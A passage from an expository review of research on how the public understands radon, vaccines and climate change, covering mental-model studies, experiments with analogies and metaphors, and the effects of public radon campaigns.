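Even so, the parents thought that failing to vaccinate a child would hurt other children about as much as the unvaccinated child. Both ratings averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 ("would hurt very much") to 4 (no effect). In terms of fuzzy-trace theory, the parents had the right gist without the mechanism. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some parents may have known about immunity but not mentioned it because they thought it was obvious.

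American doctors must give parents a CDC leaflet before vaccinating a child. The version that Downs and colleagues examined gave basic facts about the MMR vaccine but did not say how it produces immunity. The 24 parents who had read it rated it 6.1 out of 7 for helpfulness but only 3.6 for how well it explained the vaccine. A web page from a British activist group opposed to the combined vaccine covered more than the leaflet and told a more connected story. The researchers also typed the parents' search terms into six search engines of the time. They calculated that 93 percent of the parents would have found an anti-vaccine site among the first ten results.

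Downs and colleagues conclude that the parents with the simplest ideas are the most likely to be swayed by such sites, but they didn't follow the parents to see whose minds changed, and some of their results point the other way. Nine of the 16 parents in the naive group said they would seek information from a doctor or a government agency, compared with 1 of the 14 in the other group. The parents who understood more were also slightly more inclined to dwell on the risks of vaccines, although with so few people this could easily be chance.

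A misunderstanding about an experimental vaccine could be more dangerous. In *If It's Not Working, Why Would They Be Testing It?*, Chakrapani, Newman and colleagues (2013) studied how men who have sex with men in Chennai and Mumbai would understand an HIV vaccine trial. They held 12 group discussions with 68 men and interviewed 14 community leaders, outreach staff and health workers. The title paraphrases a peer educator describing how volunteers would reason, but some of the men in the groups said much the same about themselves. One said that after getting the vaccine he would feel that "nothing is going to happen to me" and that he could have sex with anyone.

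This way of thinking works with ordinary medicine, since most of what a clinic offers has already passed its tests. But researchers run a vaccine trial because they don't yet know whether the vaccine works. Some volunteers get a placebo, a dummy injection, which none of the men in the groups had heard of. Volunteers who thought they were protected might stop using condoms. They might even be at greater risk than before. In an international trial called STEP, which ended early because the vaccine was not going to work, some vaccinated volunteers turned out to be more likely to catch HIV than those on the placebo.

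The men also believed that testing positive for HIV always means having the virus. Standard tests look for antibodies, which a vaccine can cause the body to make, so a volunteer may test positive without being infected. The men's rule works at a testing center but not in a vaccine trial, so it is a clear example of the missing condition in the previous section's list. When the discussion leaders first explained how a vaccine could cause a positive test, the men did not understand. The leaders also told them that a vaccine might contain dead virus, and one man asked how anyone could know that it wouldn't go in, drink blood and come alive.

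Chakrapani and colleagues did not count how many men held each belief, and the men were imagining a trial that none of them had joined. Group discussion may also have made the men sound more alike than they were.

Some people think vaccines work against every disease. Ralambosoa, Oleffe and colleagues (2026) carried out 162 interviews and 41 group discussions in eight districts for *Community Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vaccination in Madagascar*. Parents and local leaders considered vaccination important, and the words "immunity" and "protection" came up often. But a traditional birth attendant said vaccines protect against "absolutely all diseases". Other people counted any injection as a vaccine. One local leader said that only "the vaccine" could fight malaria and that an injection had probably saved his son's life, although Madagascar had no malaria vaccine. A pastor thought healthy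 people hardly needed vaccines, which would make sense if a vaccine were a treatment.

These beliefs were most common among local leaders, healers and birth attendants, whom others go to for advice. Some of the beliefs favor vaccination, so a health worker might see no reason to correct them. But a mother who expects a vaccine to prevent every illness may later decide that it has failed when her child catches a cold, or may skip the next vaccine because she thinks the child is already protected. Both reactions would follow from the belief, though Ralambosoa and colleagues didn't report either.

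### Ozone, spray cans and how long carbon dioxide lasts

In the early 1990s, Carnegie Mellon interviewers asked people to talk about climate change. People brought up the ozone hole, aerosol spray cans and carbon dioxide, but rarely energy use. They were confusing two problems. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks ultraviolet light, and chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators made it thinner. Global warming happens mainly because carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases trap heat. The spray-can chemicals also trap heat, so the two problems are connected, but the ozone hole doesn't cause global warming.

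The confusion affected what people expected and what they proposed to do. According to Morgan, they thought climate change would bring more skin cancer, which is an effect of ozone loss. They often took the word "greenhouse" literally and imagined a hot and steamy climate. Most of their remedies were general pollution controls. They also seemed not to know that the United States had already banned the most damaging chemicals from most spray cans, so giving up hairspray did very little for the climate.

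In *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (1994), Read, Bostrom and colleagues turned the interviews into a questionnaire and gave it to 177 well-educated people. Most did not understand that any serious warming would come mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere, or that the largest source of that carbon dioxide is burning coal, oil and gas.

Reynolds, Bostrom and Read (2010) compared the answers educated people in Pittsburgh gave to a questionnaire in 1992 with those a similar group gave to the same questionnaire in 2009. The later group rarely mentioned ozone as a cause of global warming and was far more likely to name energy use. People had also begun to distinguish measures that would affect the climate from those that are merely good for the environment. But many now blamed natural cycles as well, and many still did not seem to appreciate the central role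 of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

A national survey by Yale University researchers was less encouraging. According to *Large gaps found in public understanding of climate change* (2010), large majorities of Americans still thought that the ozone hole and spray cans cause global warming, and only 45 percent understood that carbon dioxide traps heat. The results probably differed partly because the Pittsburgh samples were well educated, while Yale surveyed the whole country. The questions probably mattered too. Reynolds and colleagues looked at which causes people volunteered, and someone who would never bring up the ozone hole may still agree that it is to blame when a survey suggests it. Perhaps people thought of the ozone hole less often but had not learned a reason to reject it as a cause.

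By the 2010s, Morgan and Bostrom were concerned that people also mistakenly thought carbon dioxide leaves the air as quickly as ordinary air pollution. Pollution such as smog stays in the air for hours or days, so it would clear within days if emissions stopped. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays for hundreds of years, and some of what is in the air today came from coal that British factories burned during the Industrial Revolution.

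Dryden, Morgan and colleagues tested whether people knew this in *Public Perceptions of How Long Air Pollution and Carbon Dioxide Remain in the Atmosphere* (2018). They surveyed 119 people by mail in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, and 1,013 people online across the country. They asked respondents to imagine that the world's factories, transportation and power plants all stopped emitting common air pollution, and to say how long the amount in the air would take to fall back to its level before those sources existed. Respondents chose from six answers: hours to days, weeks to months, years, decades, centuries or never. They answered the same question about carbon dioxide.

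In the mail survey, 72 percent of people gave the same answer for smog and carbon dioxide, as did 71 percent in the online survey. Only 11 percent of the mail respondents and 15 percent of the online ones thought carbon dioxide would take longer. The average answer for both was "decades", which is much too long for smog and much too short for carbon dioxide.

Dryden and colleagues connect this to the habit of thinking of carbon dioxide as another kind of air pollution. That may be right, but people who knew how smog behaves and expected carbon dioxide to do the same would have said "days" both times. Many respondents may have known neither answer and picked something in the middle twice. The question didn't offer "don't know" as an answer. When the Yale researchers asked how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, two-thirds of people said they didn't know.

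The answers about causes are clearer evidence that people were using too broad a category. In the mail survey, 60 percent of people either wrongly believed that spray cans are a significant cause of climate change or didn't know, and 56 percent were wrong or unsure about nuclear power. The mistake about spray cans was more common among people who correctly thought that humans are the main cause of climate change (54 percent) than among those who thought that the causes are mainly natural (22 percent). The first group seem to have reasoned that climate change comes from things that harm the environment, including spray cans.

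### Whether false beliefs change what people do

Dryden and colleagues expected mistakes about how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere to affect support for immediate action, because someone who thinks it clears within a few decades could reasonably put off cutting emissions until the damage becomes obvious. About a quarter of their respondents thought that people would be able to stop any serious changes in the climate when they happened. Yet beliefs about how long carbon dioxide lasts had no detectable relation to whether people agreed that action was needed now. Agreement was related to political party and to what the researchers call "indiscriminate green beliefs". These were that nuclear power causes climate change, that spray cans cause it, and that renewable energy could reliably meet American demand for electricity. Among Republicans, the estimated chance of agreeing was 98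 percent for those who held at least one of these beliefs and 17 percent for those who held none.

A person can apparently be wrong about the causes and still want what most climate scientists want. But the numbers are very uncertain. There were only 11 Republicans in the 17 percent group, and the study's estimate of how much green beliefs multiply the odds of agreeing ranges from 7 to more than 6,000. The belief about renewable energy also isn't clearly an error. Finally, 81 percent of respondents agreed that action was needed now, so there was little disagreement to explain.

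Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has argued that group identity matters much more than knowledge. With several colleagues, he surveyed about 1,500 American adults for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). The gap between cultural groups was widest among people who did best on tests of science and arithmetic. Those people should have agreed more if ignorance were the main reason for disagreement. Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has practically no effect on the climate, while disagreeing with friends and colleagues about it can damage those relationships. In his view, people who are good at reasoning are better at defending what their group already thinks.

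Researchers who study mental models can reasonably reply that Kahan tested general knowledge of science, and someone can know a great deal of science and still have a poor idea of how the climate works. Johnson (1993), reviewing earlier research on risk, had already questioned treating knowledge and ignorance as two ends of one scale. Kahan also asked how serious people thought the risk was, not what they thought would reduce it. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cites research in which people's beliefs about the cause of climate change predicted which policy they preferred. This is only a correlation, and group loyalty could explain both the beliefs and the preferences.

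People's beliefs about climate policies also matter. For *Mental models of climate policy among the public* (2026), researchers in Ireland measured how 1,200 people thought climate change, climate policy, economic growth, and health and wellbeing affect one another. They found that people do hold mental models connecting the four. Someone could therefore understand how carbon dioxide warms the climate and still oppose a carbon tax because they expect it to slow the economy.

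The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Weber and Stern (2011) attribute the growing division in American opinion on climate change partly to the difficulty of the subject and partly to a struggle over how the public should understand it. If so, political groups may give their members a mental model as well as a loyalty. Dryden and colleagues concede that people rarely oppose a policy mainly because they lack knowledge, but argue that voters who know how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere can choose better among policies and will understand why the effort has to continue for decades.

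Kahan's argument is strongest where people's answers to a question show which group they belong to, as with climate change in the United States. It applies much less to radon, since no political party has a position on whether a basement stays radioactive. A homeowner who wrongly believes that it does may go on breathing the gas for years. The argument also applies less to a volunteer in a vaccine trial, whose decision about condoms could depend entirely on whether he thinks the vaccine protects him.

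Even without group loyalty, a frightening belief about a product doesn't always lead people to avoid it. In Kazakhstan, more than half of those who thought that irradiated food becomes radioactive still said they would probably buy it, and people who knew more about irradiation were not noticeably more willing. Orynbekov and colleagues suggest that attitudes to irradiated food are not yet firm. Shops in the region had no food labeled as irradiated, so people were guessing about whether they would buy it, as well as about what irradiation does to food.

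### Where the beliefs came from

None of these studies shows that an explanation gave anyone a false belief. The participants had spent years hearing about radon, vaccines or the climate from teachers, reporters, doctors and friends, and nobody had recorded what they heard. Morgan's account of where the radon belief came from is a good guess, but his team didn't compare people who had heard about nuclear waste with people who hadn't.

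The evidence doesn't show that the CDC leaflet kept parents from understanding how vaccines work. The leaflet left this out, and many of the parents who had read it couldn't explain it, but they might have been equally unable to if they had never seen it. At most, it failed to fill a gap in their knowledge that was already there. Only 6 of the 30 parents hadn't read the leaflet, too few for a useful comparison even if they had been similar to the others in every other way.

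The Pittsburgh surveys from 1992 and 2009 show a change, but the respondents were different people, and climate change had become a major political issue by the second survey. Some explanation may well have taught people to stop blaming the ozone hole, but it's impossible to tell from the surveys which one.

The group discussions in India come closest to showing an explanation causing a false belief. The man who worried that a virus might come back to life had just heard the discussion leader call it dead. "Dead" is more likely to make someone think of revival than "broken into pieces" is, so a different wording might have prevented the worry. But the researchers didn't try another wording on a different group, and the man came up with the idea that the virus would drink blood himself.

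Dryden and colleagues suspect that politicians and campaigners who call carbon dioxide "pollution" have made the confusion with smog worse. Their surveys couldn't test this, because respondents could already have been hearing the word for years. A test would need to randomly assign people to receive the same explanation with or without the word.

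## Experiments that changed the explanation

In experiments on radon, climate change and vaccines, researchers gave different people different explanations of the same hazard. Most wanted to know which explanation worked best. Few set out to test whether an explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation, so the evidence on that question is mostly indirect.

### Radon brochures and maps

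In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distributed a radon brochure, the *Citizen's Guide*, to homeowners nationwide. *Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) describes two alternative brochures based on research into mental models and reading comprehension. They contained roughly the same expert facts as the EPA's but met higher standards for content, structure and organization. These differences can matter a good deal. For example, if a brochure mentions on one page that radon decays within days and on another that a contractor can keep it out, readers have to work out for themselves that a repaired house soon becomes safe.

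Bostrom and colleagues then tested all three brochures by asking people to think aloud, solve problems, and take a true-false test on which they could say how unsure they were. All three brochures taught readers what they stated outright, but readers of the two new ones were better at drawing conclusions that the text did not spell out. If the researchers had tested only the stated facts, they would have judged the three about equally good.

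The same four researchers developed the approach and tested it. The new brochures also differed from the old one in several ways, so it is hard to tell which change helped. The result suggests that the *Citizen's Guide* left gaps that a better-organized text could fill, but not that it gave anyone a false belief.

An earlier and much larger experiment makes it doubtful that any brochure could be best at everything. New York State's energy agency had placed radon monitors in about 2,300 homes. *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment* (Johnson and Fisher, 1989) reports what happened when the households received their first readings in December 1986, along with different materials to help interpret them. Interviewers telephoned the households in the summer of 1986 and again soon after the mailing.

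The researchers prepared four booklets. Two gave the risk in numbers, such as how many people in 1,000 would get lung cancer at a given radon level, and two described it in words. Within each pair, one booklet gave instructions for each level, and the other encouraged readers to judge for themselves, as a consumer magazine might. Other households got an EPA brochure or a one-page fact sheet.

The booklet that used words rather than numbers and left the decision to readers improved their scores on a radon quiz the most. The two booklets with numbers brought people's sense of their own risk closest to the technical estimate. The booklets that gave instructions, and the EPA's brochure, reduced how much people were willing to pay for further information. The best booklet for satisfying people's curiosity was therefore not the best one for improving their quiz scores. Johnson and Fisher conclude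 that communicators have to decide what they want readers to be able to do before they can say which text is best.

Readers also tended to overestimate the risk. Johnson and Fisher estimate that, on average, people took away a risk about ten times as large as the technical one, although this figure depends on many assumptions. Other things being equal, people who got the one-page fact sheet were more worried afterward than readers of three of the four booklets. The fact sheet may have just reassured people less than the booklets did, rather than alarming them, since most of the readings were low and average concern about radon fell after the mailing from 4.2 to 3.4 on a ten-point scale.

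Concern about hazardous waste also fell, from 4.3 to 3.6, although nobody had told these households anything new about it. Perhaps people reasoned that if one invisible poison was less of a threat than they had feared, another probably was too. If so, the news about radon caused a misgeneralization. But Johnson and Fisher had no comparison group that received neither a reading nor an explanation, so concern about hazardous waste might have fallen between the summer and the winter anyway.

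Explaining how radon causes harm may not persuade people that it could be in their own homes. In a nationally representative experiment with 1,700 adults in Ireland, *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (2023) found that information about radon made people more likely to believe that exposure would hurt them, but no more likely to believe that they were exposed. Interactive maps of radon risk did change people's minds about exposure and made them more willing to test. Maps that gave a frequency, such as 1 in 5 homes in the area, worked better than maps that only labeled a home as high risk. The best map made 72 percent more people willing to test than the map Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency was using at the time. The experiment measured willingness, so some of those people may never have ordered a test.

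In one of the map results, some maps divided the country into areas of high and low risk, while others added a "moderate" category. People in the moderate areas thought their risk was higher when the map included that category, and people in the high-risk areas were no less concerned when the map included it. Merging three categories into two therefore made people in the middle see less risk, with no benefit to anyone else. A writer who explains a hazard makes the same kind of choice about what to merge, although a map like this isn't strictly a hazard explanation.

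### The atmosphere as a bathtub

Much of the experimental work on climate change concerns a single idea. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air when people emit it faster than oceans and plants remove it. The amount in the air is a stock, emissions are the inflow and natural removal is the outflow, so that over any period

change in stock = inflow − outflow.

Suppose people emit 7.8 billion tons of carbon a year and nature removes 3.1 billion. Even if emissions stop growing, the air gains 4.7 billion tons every year, or 47 billion in a decade. If people cut emissions in half, to 3.9 billion, the air still gains 0.8 billion a year. The amount of carbon in the air stops rising only when emissions fall to 3.1 billion, a cut of about 60 percent.

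*Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) reports on 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took a test called the climate stabilization task. The students read an official summary of climate science that explained how carbon dioxide accumulates. They then saw a graph in which the amount in the air rises and levels off by 2100, and had to draw the emissions and removal that would produce it. Although three-fifths of them had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 84 percent drew lines that were inconsistent with how carbon dioxide accumulates. Most thought the amount in the air could level off while emissions stayed above removal. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compare this to arguing that a bathtub will never overflow even though water runs in faster than it drains.

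The usual explanation is pattern matching. The graph shows atmospheric carbon dioxide leveling off, so people draw emissions that level off too. Someone who reasons this way will expect the climate problem to stop getting worse as soon as emissions stop growing, and may see no urgency in cutting them.

Several researchers have tried explaining the atmosphere as a bathtub, which people should already understand. In *Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub*, Guy, Kashima and colleagues thought the original task was unnecessarily hard because it used technical language and showed five graphs when only one was needed. They wrote a short story in which an accident contaminates the local water supply and the reader has to run the bath to flush the pipes. The reader comes back to find the tub nearly full, turns the tap down and sees the water still rising, but more slowly. Participants also read an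 account of carbon in the atmosphere and matched its parts to those of the story. They then estimated the emissions level that would stabilize carbon dioxide by 2030. Guy and colleagues gave them the figures of 7.8 and 3.1 billion tons used above and counted 3.1 as the right answer.

The first sample was 100 students. The story helped those who got the figures in a sentence, whose average answer was 3.9 with the story and 5.3 without it. It did not help those who got the figures in a line graph. Among students who had read the story, 17 percent of those given the sentence gave exactly the right answer, compared with none of those given the graph. The story helped only a little in a second sample of 335 members of the Australian public, whose average answer was 5.1 with the story and 5.8 without it. Even with both the story and the sentence, only 11 percent gave exactly the right answer.

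People seem more likely to rely on pattern matching when they see a line graph. In both samples, people who saw a graph gave higher estimates on average than people who read the same numbers in words. Guy and colleagues advise against using line graphs to explain flows to the public.

In *Knowing how and knowing when*, Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019) asked whether people already understand accumulation but fail to see when they need it. They gave a simplified version of the stabilization task to 214 people in a free online sustainability course. They then randomly assigned each person to answer a direct question about carbon dioxide, answer a direct question about a bathtub, or read an explanation comparing the two. Both questions were about how inflow and outflow must be related for the amount to stop rising. Everyone then did the original task again.

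| What people did in between | Right the first time | Right on the direct question | Right the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a question about carbon dioxide (74 people) | 26% | 54% | 24% |
| Answered a question about a bathtub (77 people) | 17% | 70% | 29% |
| Read a bathtub explanation (63 people) | 22% | – | 30% |

Most people answered the bathtub question correctly, but moments later most of the same people failed to apply the idea to the atmosphere. Any benefit from reading the explanation could have been due to chance, even though the explanation contained everything they needed. Answering the bathtub question may have helped slightly, but that result is also uncertain (p = 0.08).

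When Sterner and colleagues asked people how they had reached their final answers, about a quarter gave reasons that amounted to pattern matching. Others thought that carbon dioxide would level off if the gap between emissions and removal stayed the same, as though last year's surplus had disappeared. Some thought that emissions had to fall below removal to make up for the years in which they had been higher. That would lower the amount in the air, but the task only required it to stop rising. Another 17 percent wrote about deforestation, population growth and other things they knew about climate change, often describing what they expected or wanted to happen instead of solving the problem. One explanation is unlikely to correct all of these mistakes. Readers who forget last year's carbon need to be told that it is still in the air, but this would not help readers who already think they must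 make up for past emissions.

### Talking it over

Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, describe the gains from earlier comparisons, including those tested by Guy, by Newell and by Moxnes and Saysel, as minor, and test discussion instead. At an Australian university, 141 students and staff read about carbon dioxide and were asked to choose which of four graphs of future emissions would stabilize it. Forty-four percent chose correctly, as high as any earlier study had reported, perhaps because choosing a graph is easier than drawing one. Some participants then spent ten minutes reconsidering alone, while the others spent the time in an online chat room, in pairs or groups of four, where they could see each other's first answers and reasons and had to agree on an answer.

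Reconsidering alone did not improve people's answers. They were told to question their assumptions, but 80 percent typed nothing in the ten minutes. Pairs went from 53 to 65 percent correct, which could be chance. In the groups of four, 41 percent of people had been right at first, and 75 percent of the groups agreed on the right answer after discussion.

The 75 percent figure overstates the improvement, because one member who is right can persuade the rest of the group. Fifteen of the 20 groups had at least one member who had chosen correctly at the start, and 15 groups ended up with the correct answer, though two of those had no member who had been right before. When Xie and colleagues asked group members which graph they would have picked themselves, 61 percent chose the right one. This is a better measure of what people learned, and it still shows a larger improvement than any bathtub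 explanation had produced in the other experiments.

The groups may have succeeded because people heard objections to their own mistakes. In people's initial written reasons, a faulty idea of how emissions and removal affect the concentration was more common (28 percent) than pattern matching (21 percent). One person thought that if emissions equaled removal, the concentration would drop to zero. The writer of a leaflet can only address the mistakes they anticipated, while someone in a discussion can respond to what another person has just said. But people in the groups also got to read several other people's reasons, and Xie and colleagues can't rule out that reading them would have been enough.

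None of this work shows that people who understand accumulation want faster action. Before Xie's task, 69 percent of participants wanted significant action on climate change now, 31 percent preferred gradual, low-cost steps, and nobody wanted to wait until they were sure there was a problem. Afterwards, 81 percent wanted action now, but whether people had answered correctly did not reliably predict their view. Support rose in every group, including the people who had sat alone and learned nothing. Perhaps half an hour on the subject made it seem more urgent, or perhaps people guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

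Among Guy's students, too, those who wanted action now were no more accurate about emissions than those who preferred to go gradually. But 81 percent of the students who had read the bathtub story wanted action now even at significant cost, compared with 52 percent of those who had not. The story, in which poisoned water rises toward the edge of a tub, may alarm readers whether or not they learn anything from it. In the public sample, it made no clear difference overall. Among people who had not finished school, 12 percent of those who read it wanted action now, compared with 35 percent of those who did not, but this subgroup had fewer than 40 people. In Sterner's online course, 93 percent of those who answered a question about policy already wanted strong action, though most of the class had failed the task.

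### A drain that changes

A climate scientist could object that the bathtub is itself a misleading simplification, because natural removal falls when emissions fall. Guy and colleagues told readers that a drain can let out only a certain amount of water at once and that natural removal has stayed fairly constant. But oceans and plants take up as much carbon dioxide as they do because people have put so much into the air. If people cut emissions to 3.1 billion tons and removal then dropped to 2 billion, the air would again be gaining 1.1 billion tons a year, and people would have to cut further. Sterner and colleagues note that net emissions must eventually fall to zero for the amount in the air to stabilize.

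The equation still holds, because it doesn't require a constant outflow, but the objection affects some of the scores. Someone who knew that removal would shrink and told Guy and colleagues that emissions should be 2 billion tons would not have counted as correct. The share of people who answered exactly 3.1 therefore measures how many assumed that removal would stay constant. The main findings still hold, because the average answer in every group was well above 3.1. With a lower target, most people would have been further off, and those who did best would still have come closest.

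The objection does not affect the 84 percent failure rate among the graduate students, because they drew their own line for removal and could make it fall. An answer was wrong only if the emissions line did not come down to meet the removal line. Sterner and colleagues dealt with the objection differently, by making the correct graph one in which emissions and removal meet and then decline together.

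Another problem is that a real bathtub drains faster when the water is deeper, because the pressure at the drain is higher. Suppose that a drain removes 1 percent of the water each minute and the tap adds 2 liters a minute. The level will settle when the tub holds 200 liters, because the drain then also removes 2 liters a minute. Anyone who pictured this tub would conclude that steady emissions eventually produce a steady amount of carbon dioxide, which is the answer that researchers attribute to pattern matching. That conclusion is wrong for the atmosphere, because carbon dioxide lasts so long there. None of the answers that Sterner and colleagues quote suggests that anyone reasoned this way. But a writer who uses the comparison is relying on readers to imagine a simpler tub, which drains at the same rate however deep the water is.

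### Castles, raincoats and video games

Health writers also often explain vaccines by comparison. In *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, Flusberg, Mackey and Semino (2024) tested ten comparisons, most of them adapted from real ones, on 301 Americans in June 2022. Everyone read answers to five common questions, such as how vaccines work and why anyone should get one that isn't 100 percent effective. A randomly chosen third read plain answers. The rest read answers with the same information built around an extended comparison, which the researchers call an explanatory metaphor. For example, answers about how vaccines work compared the body to a castle with archers on the wall (antibodies) and elite troops inside (memory cells), or to a bank with security cameras and guards.

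People rated their agreement with 24 statements about vaccines before and after reading. The average rose from 4.98 to 5.23 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more favorable and accurate views. It rose by about the same amount in both groups, so the metaphors made no difference to overall attitudes. The messages may not have caused the increase. No group read about something unrelated, and people who answer the same questions twice within twenty minutes may well guess how the researchers want their answers to change.

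The one possible exception was the question of whether natural immunity is better than a vaccine, on which people who had read metaphors changed their minds more. These metaphors compared vaccination to a pilot's flight simulator or a school fire drill. But the researchers tested eight sets of statements separately, so one such result (p = 0.036) would not be surprising by chance alone.

The metaphors had a clearer effect on how people explained vaccines to others. After each message, people wrote what they would tell a friend who asked the same question. Those who had read metaphors wrote about 18 percent more, roughly 28 words per answer instead of 24. Most of them did not repeat the metaphor. The most popular metaphor compared a vaccine to a raincoat, which protects imperfectly and less well in a storm, and 27 percent of its readers reused it. Only 7 percent reused one that compared vaccinating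 low-risk people to mobilizing the safer regions of a country at war. People had also found that metaphor harder to understand than the plain answer. Flusberg and colleagues suggest that metaphors help people organize what they know. That may be right, but longer answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

Some of the answers were wrong. One person wrote that the body's cells fight a virus like warriors and that the vaccine comes in as a backup if they fail, but in the castle story the vaccine only trains the troops. Of the 22 people who reused the castle, 9 mentioned only one line of defense, as did 14 of the 23 who reused the bank. Their answers left out the part that explains why a vaccinated person can catch a virus and still avoid serious illness.

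Other readers used a metaphor to argue against the point it was meant to support. One message compared a quickly developed vaccine to an update for an existing video game. A reader replied that new features are often buggy and slow down the whole game, and that the developers then have to rush to fix them. That is a reasonable conclusion about video games, but presumably not one the message was meant to suggest. Yet the reader may have already distrusted new vaccines and found the metaphor a good way to express it.

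The most troubling result is that scores on three statements about how vaccines work fell after people read the messages, with or without metaphors, although the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Two of the statements were false: that vaccines contain new antibodies, and that they are designed to target and neutralize viruses in the body. Flusberg and colleagues attribute the drop to the statements' wording, because a vaccine does lead the body to make antibodies that neutralize viruses. But people who had just read so much about antibodies may also have concluded that the injection contains them. Someone who believes this might expect to be protected immediately. Researchers could check by asking people how soon a vaccine begins to work.

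Flusberg and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments on metaphors. Scherer and colleagues found that people were more willing to get a flu vaccine after reading a description of flu as a beast, a riot, an army or a weed than after reading a plain one. The effect was most consistent among people who already got the vaccine sometimes. The metaphors seem to have worked even though an army, for example, is a poor description of a virus. Ervas and colleagues tested a message that compared people to bees who must work together to protect the hive. Readers found it more convincing than a message without the bees, but were no more inclined to get vaccinated. As Flusberg and colleagues report them, neither result concerns what people understood about vaccines.

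### Explanations that made things worse

Only one experiment in these three fields clearly shows an explanation adding to people's errors. In that experiment, which Guy and colleagues describe, Moxnes and Saysel (2009) asked people to estimate, decade by decade, the emissions that would stabilize carbon dioxide. Some participants first read about keeping a steady flow of air in a mattress that children play on, with no mention of the atmosphere. Others had to imagine the atmosphere as a balloon with one opening that lets air in and another that lets it out. Everyone tended to choose emissions that were too high, but the mattress group overestimated the least. The balloon group overestimated the most, even compared with people who had read no comparison.

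Few writers would have predicted this result, because the two comparisons are so alike. One possible reason for it is that a balloon stretches, so a reader may feel that there is always room for a little more air, or that a fuller balloon will push air out faster. Another is that the mattress readers had no chance to be distracted by what they already believed about the climate. Checking the comparisons for accuracy would not have shown which one was harmful, since each has an inflow, an outflow and a stock.

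Guy's line graphs and Ireland's two-category maps are weaker examples. In each case, people who saw one version of the information made larger errors, or thought the risk was lower, than people who saw another. These results show that the choice of format can cause errors, but not that either version was worse than giving people no information. They also concern how to present quantities rather than how to explain a hazard's workings.

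In the other climate experiments, explanations failed to remove an error. The graduate students had read a correct account of how carbon dioxide accumulates, and Sterner's participants had read a correct account of a bathtub, but most of them still got the task wrong. Readers who had trouble drawing conclusions from the EPA's radon guide seem mainly to have lacked connections between facts, which may be why rewriting the brochure helped with radon while explaining the bathtub helped so little with the climate task. The vaccine research mainly measured attitudes, and the mistakes turned up only because Flusberg and colleagues let people write freely. They didn't count how many people made such mistakes after reading the plain answers, so we can't tell whether the metaphors produced more of them.

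Explanations may cause errors more often than this short list suggests. Most of the experiments compared one explanation with another, and some used questions that nearly everyone already gets wrong. Of the 63 people who read Sterner's bathtub explanation, only about 14 had chosen the right graph beforehand, so at most about 14 could have switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Moxnes and Saysel could detect harm because they asked for a number, and someone whose answer is already too high can still give a higher one.

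## What happened when simplified explanations were used in public campaigns

A public campaign gives millions of people the same explanation. How they then behave matters more than how they answer a questionnaire, but there is usually no comparison group. In the four cases below, officials gave short explanations about radon, carbon dioxide, COVID-19 vaccines and iodine tablets, and many people may have concluded more than the facts supported.

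### The first radon guide

EPA and CDC's *A Citizen's Guide To Radon* (1986) told homeowners how radon gets into a house and how to test for it with a detector costing between $10 and $50. The advice depended on the test result in picocuries per liter (pCi/L), a measure of radioactivity in the air. People whose homes measured above 200 pCi/L were advised to act within weeks, those between 20 and 200 within months, and those between 4 and 20 within a few years. People with results below 4 probably didn't need to test again.

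The EPA mailed hundreds of thousands of copies of its radon guide without knowing how many people thought radon contaminates a house permanently. Morgan argues that people who believed this may have rationally decided not to test.

In the guide, EPA and CDC urged people to reduce their radon levels permanently, said most homes could get down to about 4 pCi/L, and referred readers to another booklet for the methods. But they didn't say what a repair would cost, or that radon decays within days. They also mentioned that worries about indoor radon began with houses built from materials "contaminated by waste from uranium mines". Someone who already believed that radon contaminates a house permanently could easily take this as confirmation.

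Morgan's argument is plausible, but he doesn't report that people with the false belief tested less often than others. *An Evaluation Of Strategies For Promoting Effective Radon Mitigation* (Doyle, McClelland and colleagues, 1990), an EPA-funded study, suggests other reasons for doing nothing. People can't see or smell radon, they have usually lived with it for years without any sign of harm, and there is no company to blame for it. Earlier researchers had found that apathy was the most common reaction to radon, and people who aren't worried won't test, whatever they believe about repairs.

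Doyle and colleagues studied a campaign in the Washington, D.C. area that sold about 100,000 radon test kits. They sent a survey to 920 households that had bought one and combined the answers with sales and census figures. The table shows their estimates for single-family homes with radon above 4 pCi/L.

| Step | Homes above 4 pCi/L |
|---|---|
| In the area the campaign covered | 381,714 |
| Bought a kit | 24,811 |
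| Used it and sent it to the laboratory | 13,845 |
| Said they had tried to reduce the radon | 2,043 |
| Had spent money and could name the method | 1,093 |
| Tested again afterward | 376 |

The households that tested also received EPA's guide and its booklet on repairs. Doyle and colleagues suspect these materials misled some people into thinking they could fix even a level above 20 by opening a window or sealing a few cracks. EPA and CDC had recommended opening windows as an immediate step but warned that it was generally not a long-term solution. Readers may have remembered the step and forgotten the warning, as the medical students did with their analogies.

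The Washington figures can't show whether this happened, because everyone who got a test result through the campaign also got the booklets. Perhaps people would have opened their windows anyway, since doing so is free and seems sensible for any gas. To find out, researchers would have needed to send some homeowners their results with different advice or none. The New York experiment described earlier compared EPA's brochure with other explanations, but not with no explanation at all.

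Doyle and colleagues also telephoned 303 recent home buyers in Boulder County, Colorado, where there had been no intensive campaign. Of their homes, 135 had been tested for radon before the sale closed, and 28 of those were above 4 pCi/L. In 13 of the 28 (46 percent), the radon had been reduced and the home retested. In Washington, the figure for homes that tested above 4 pCi/L was 2.7 percent.

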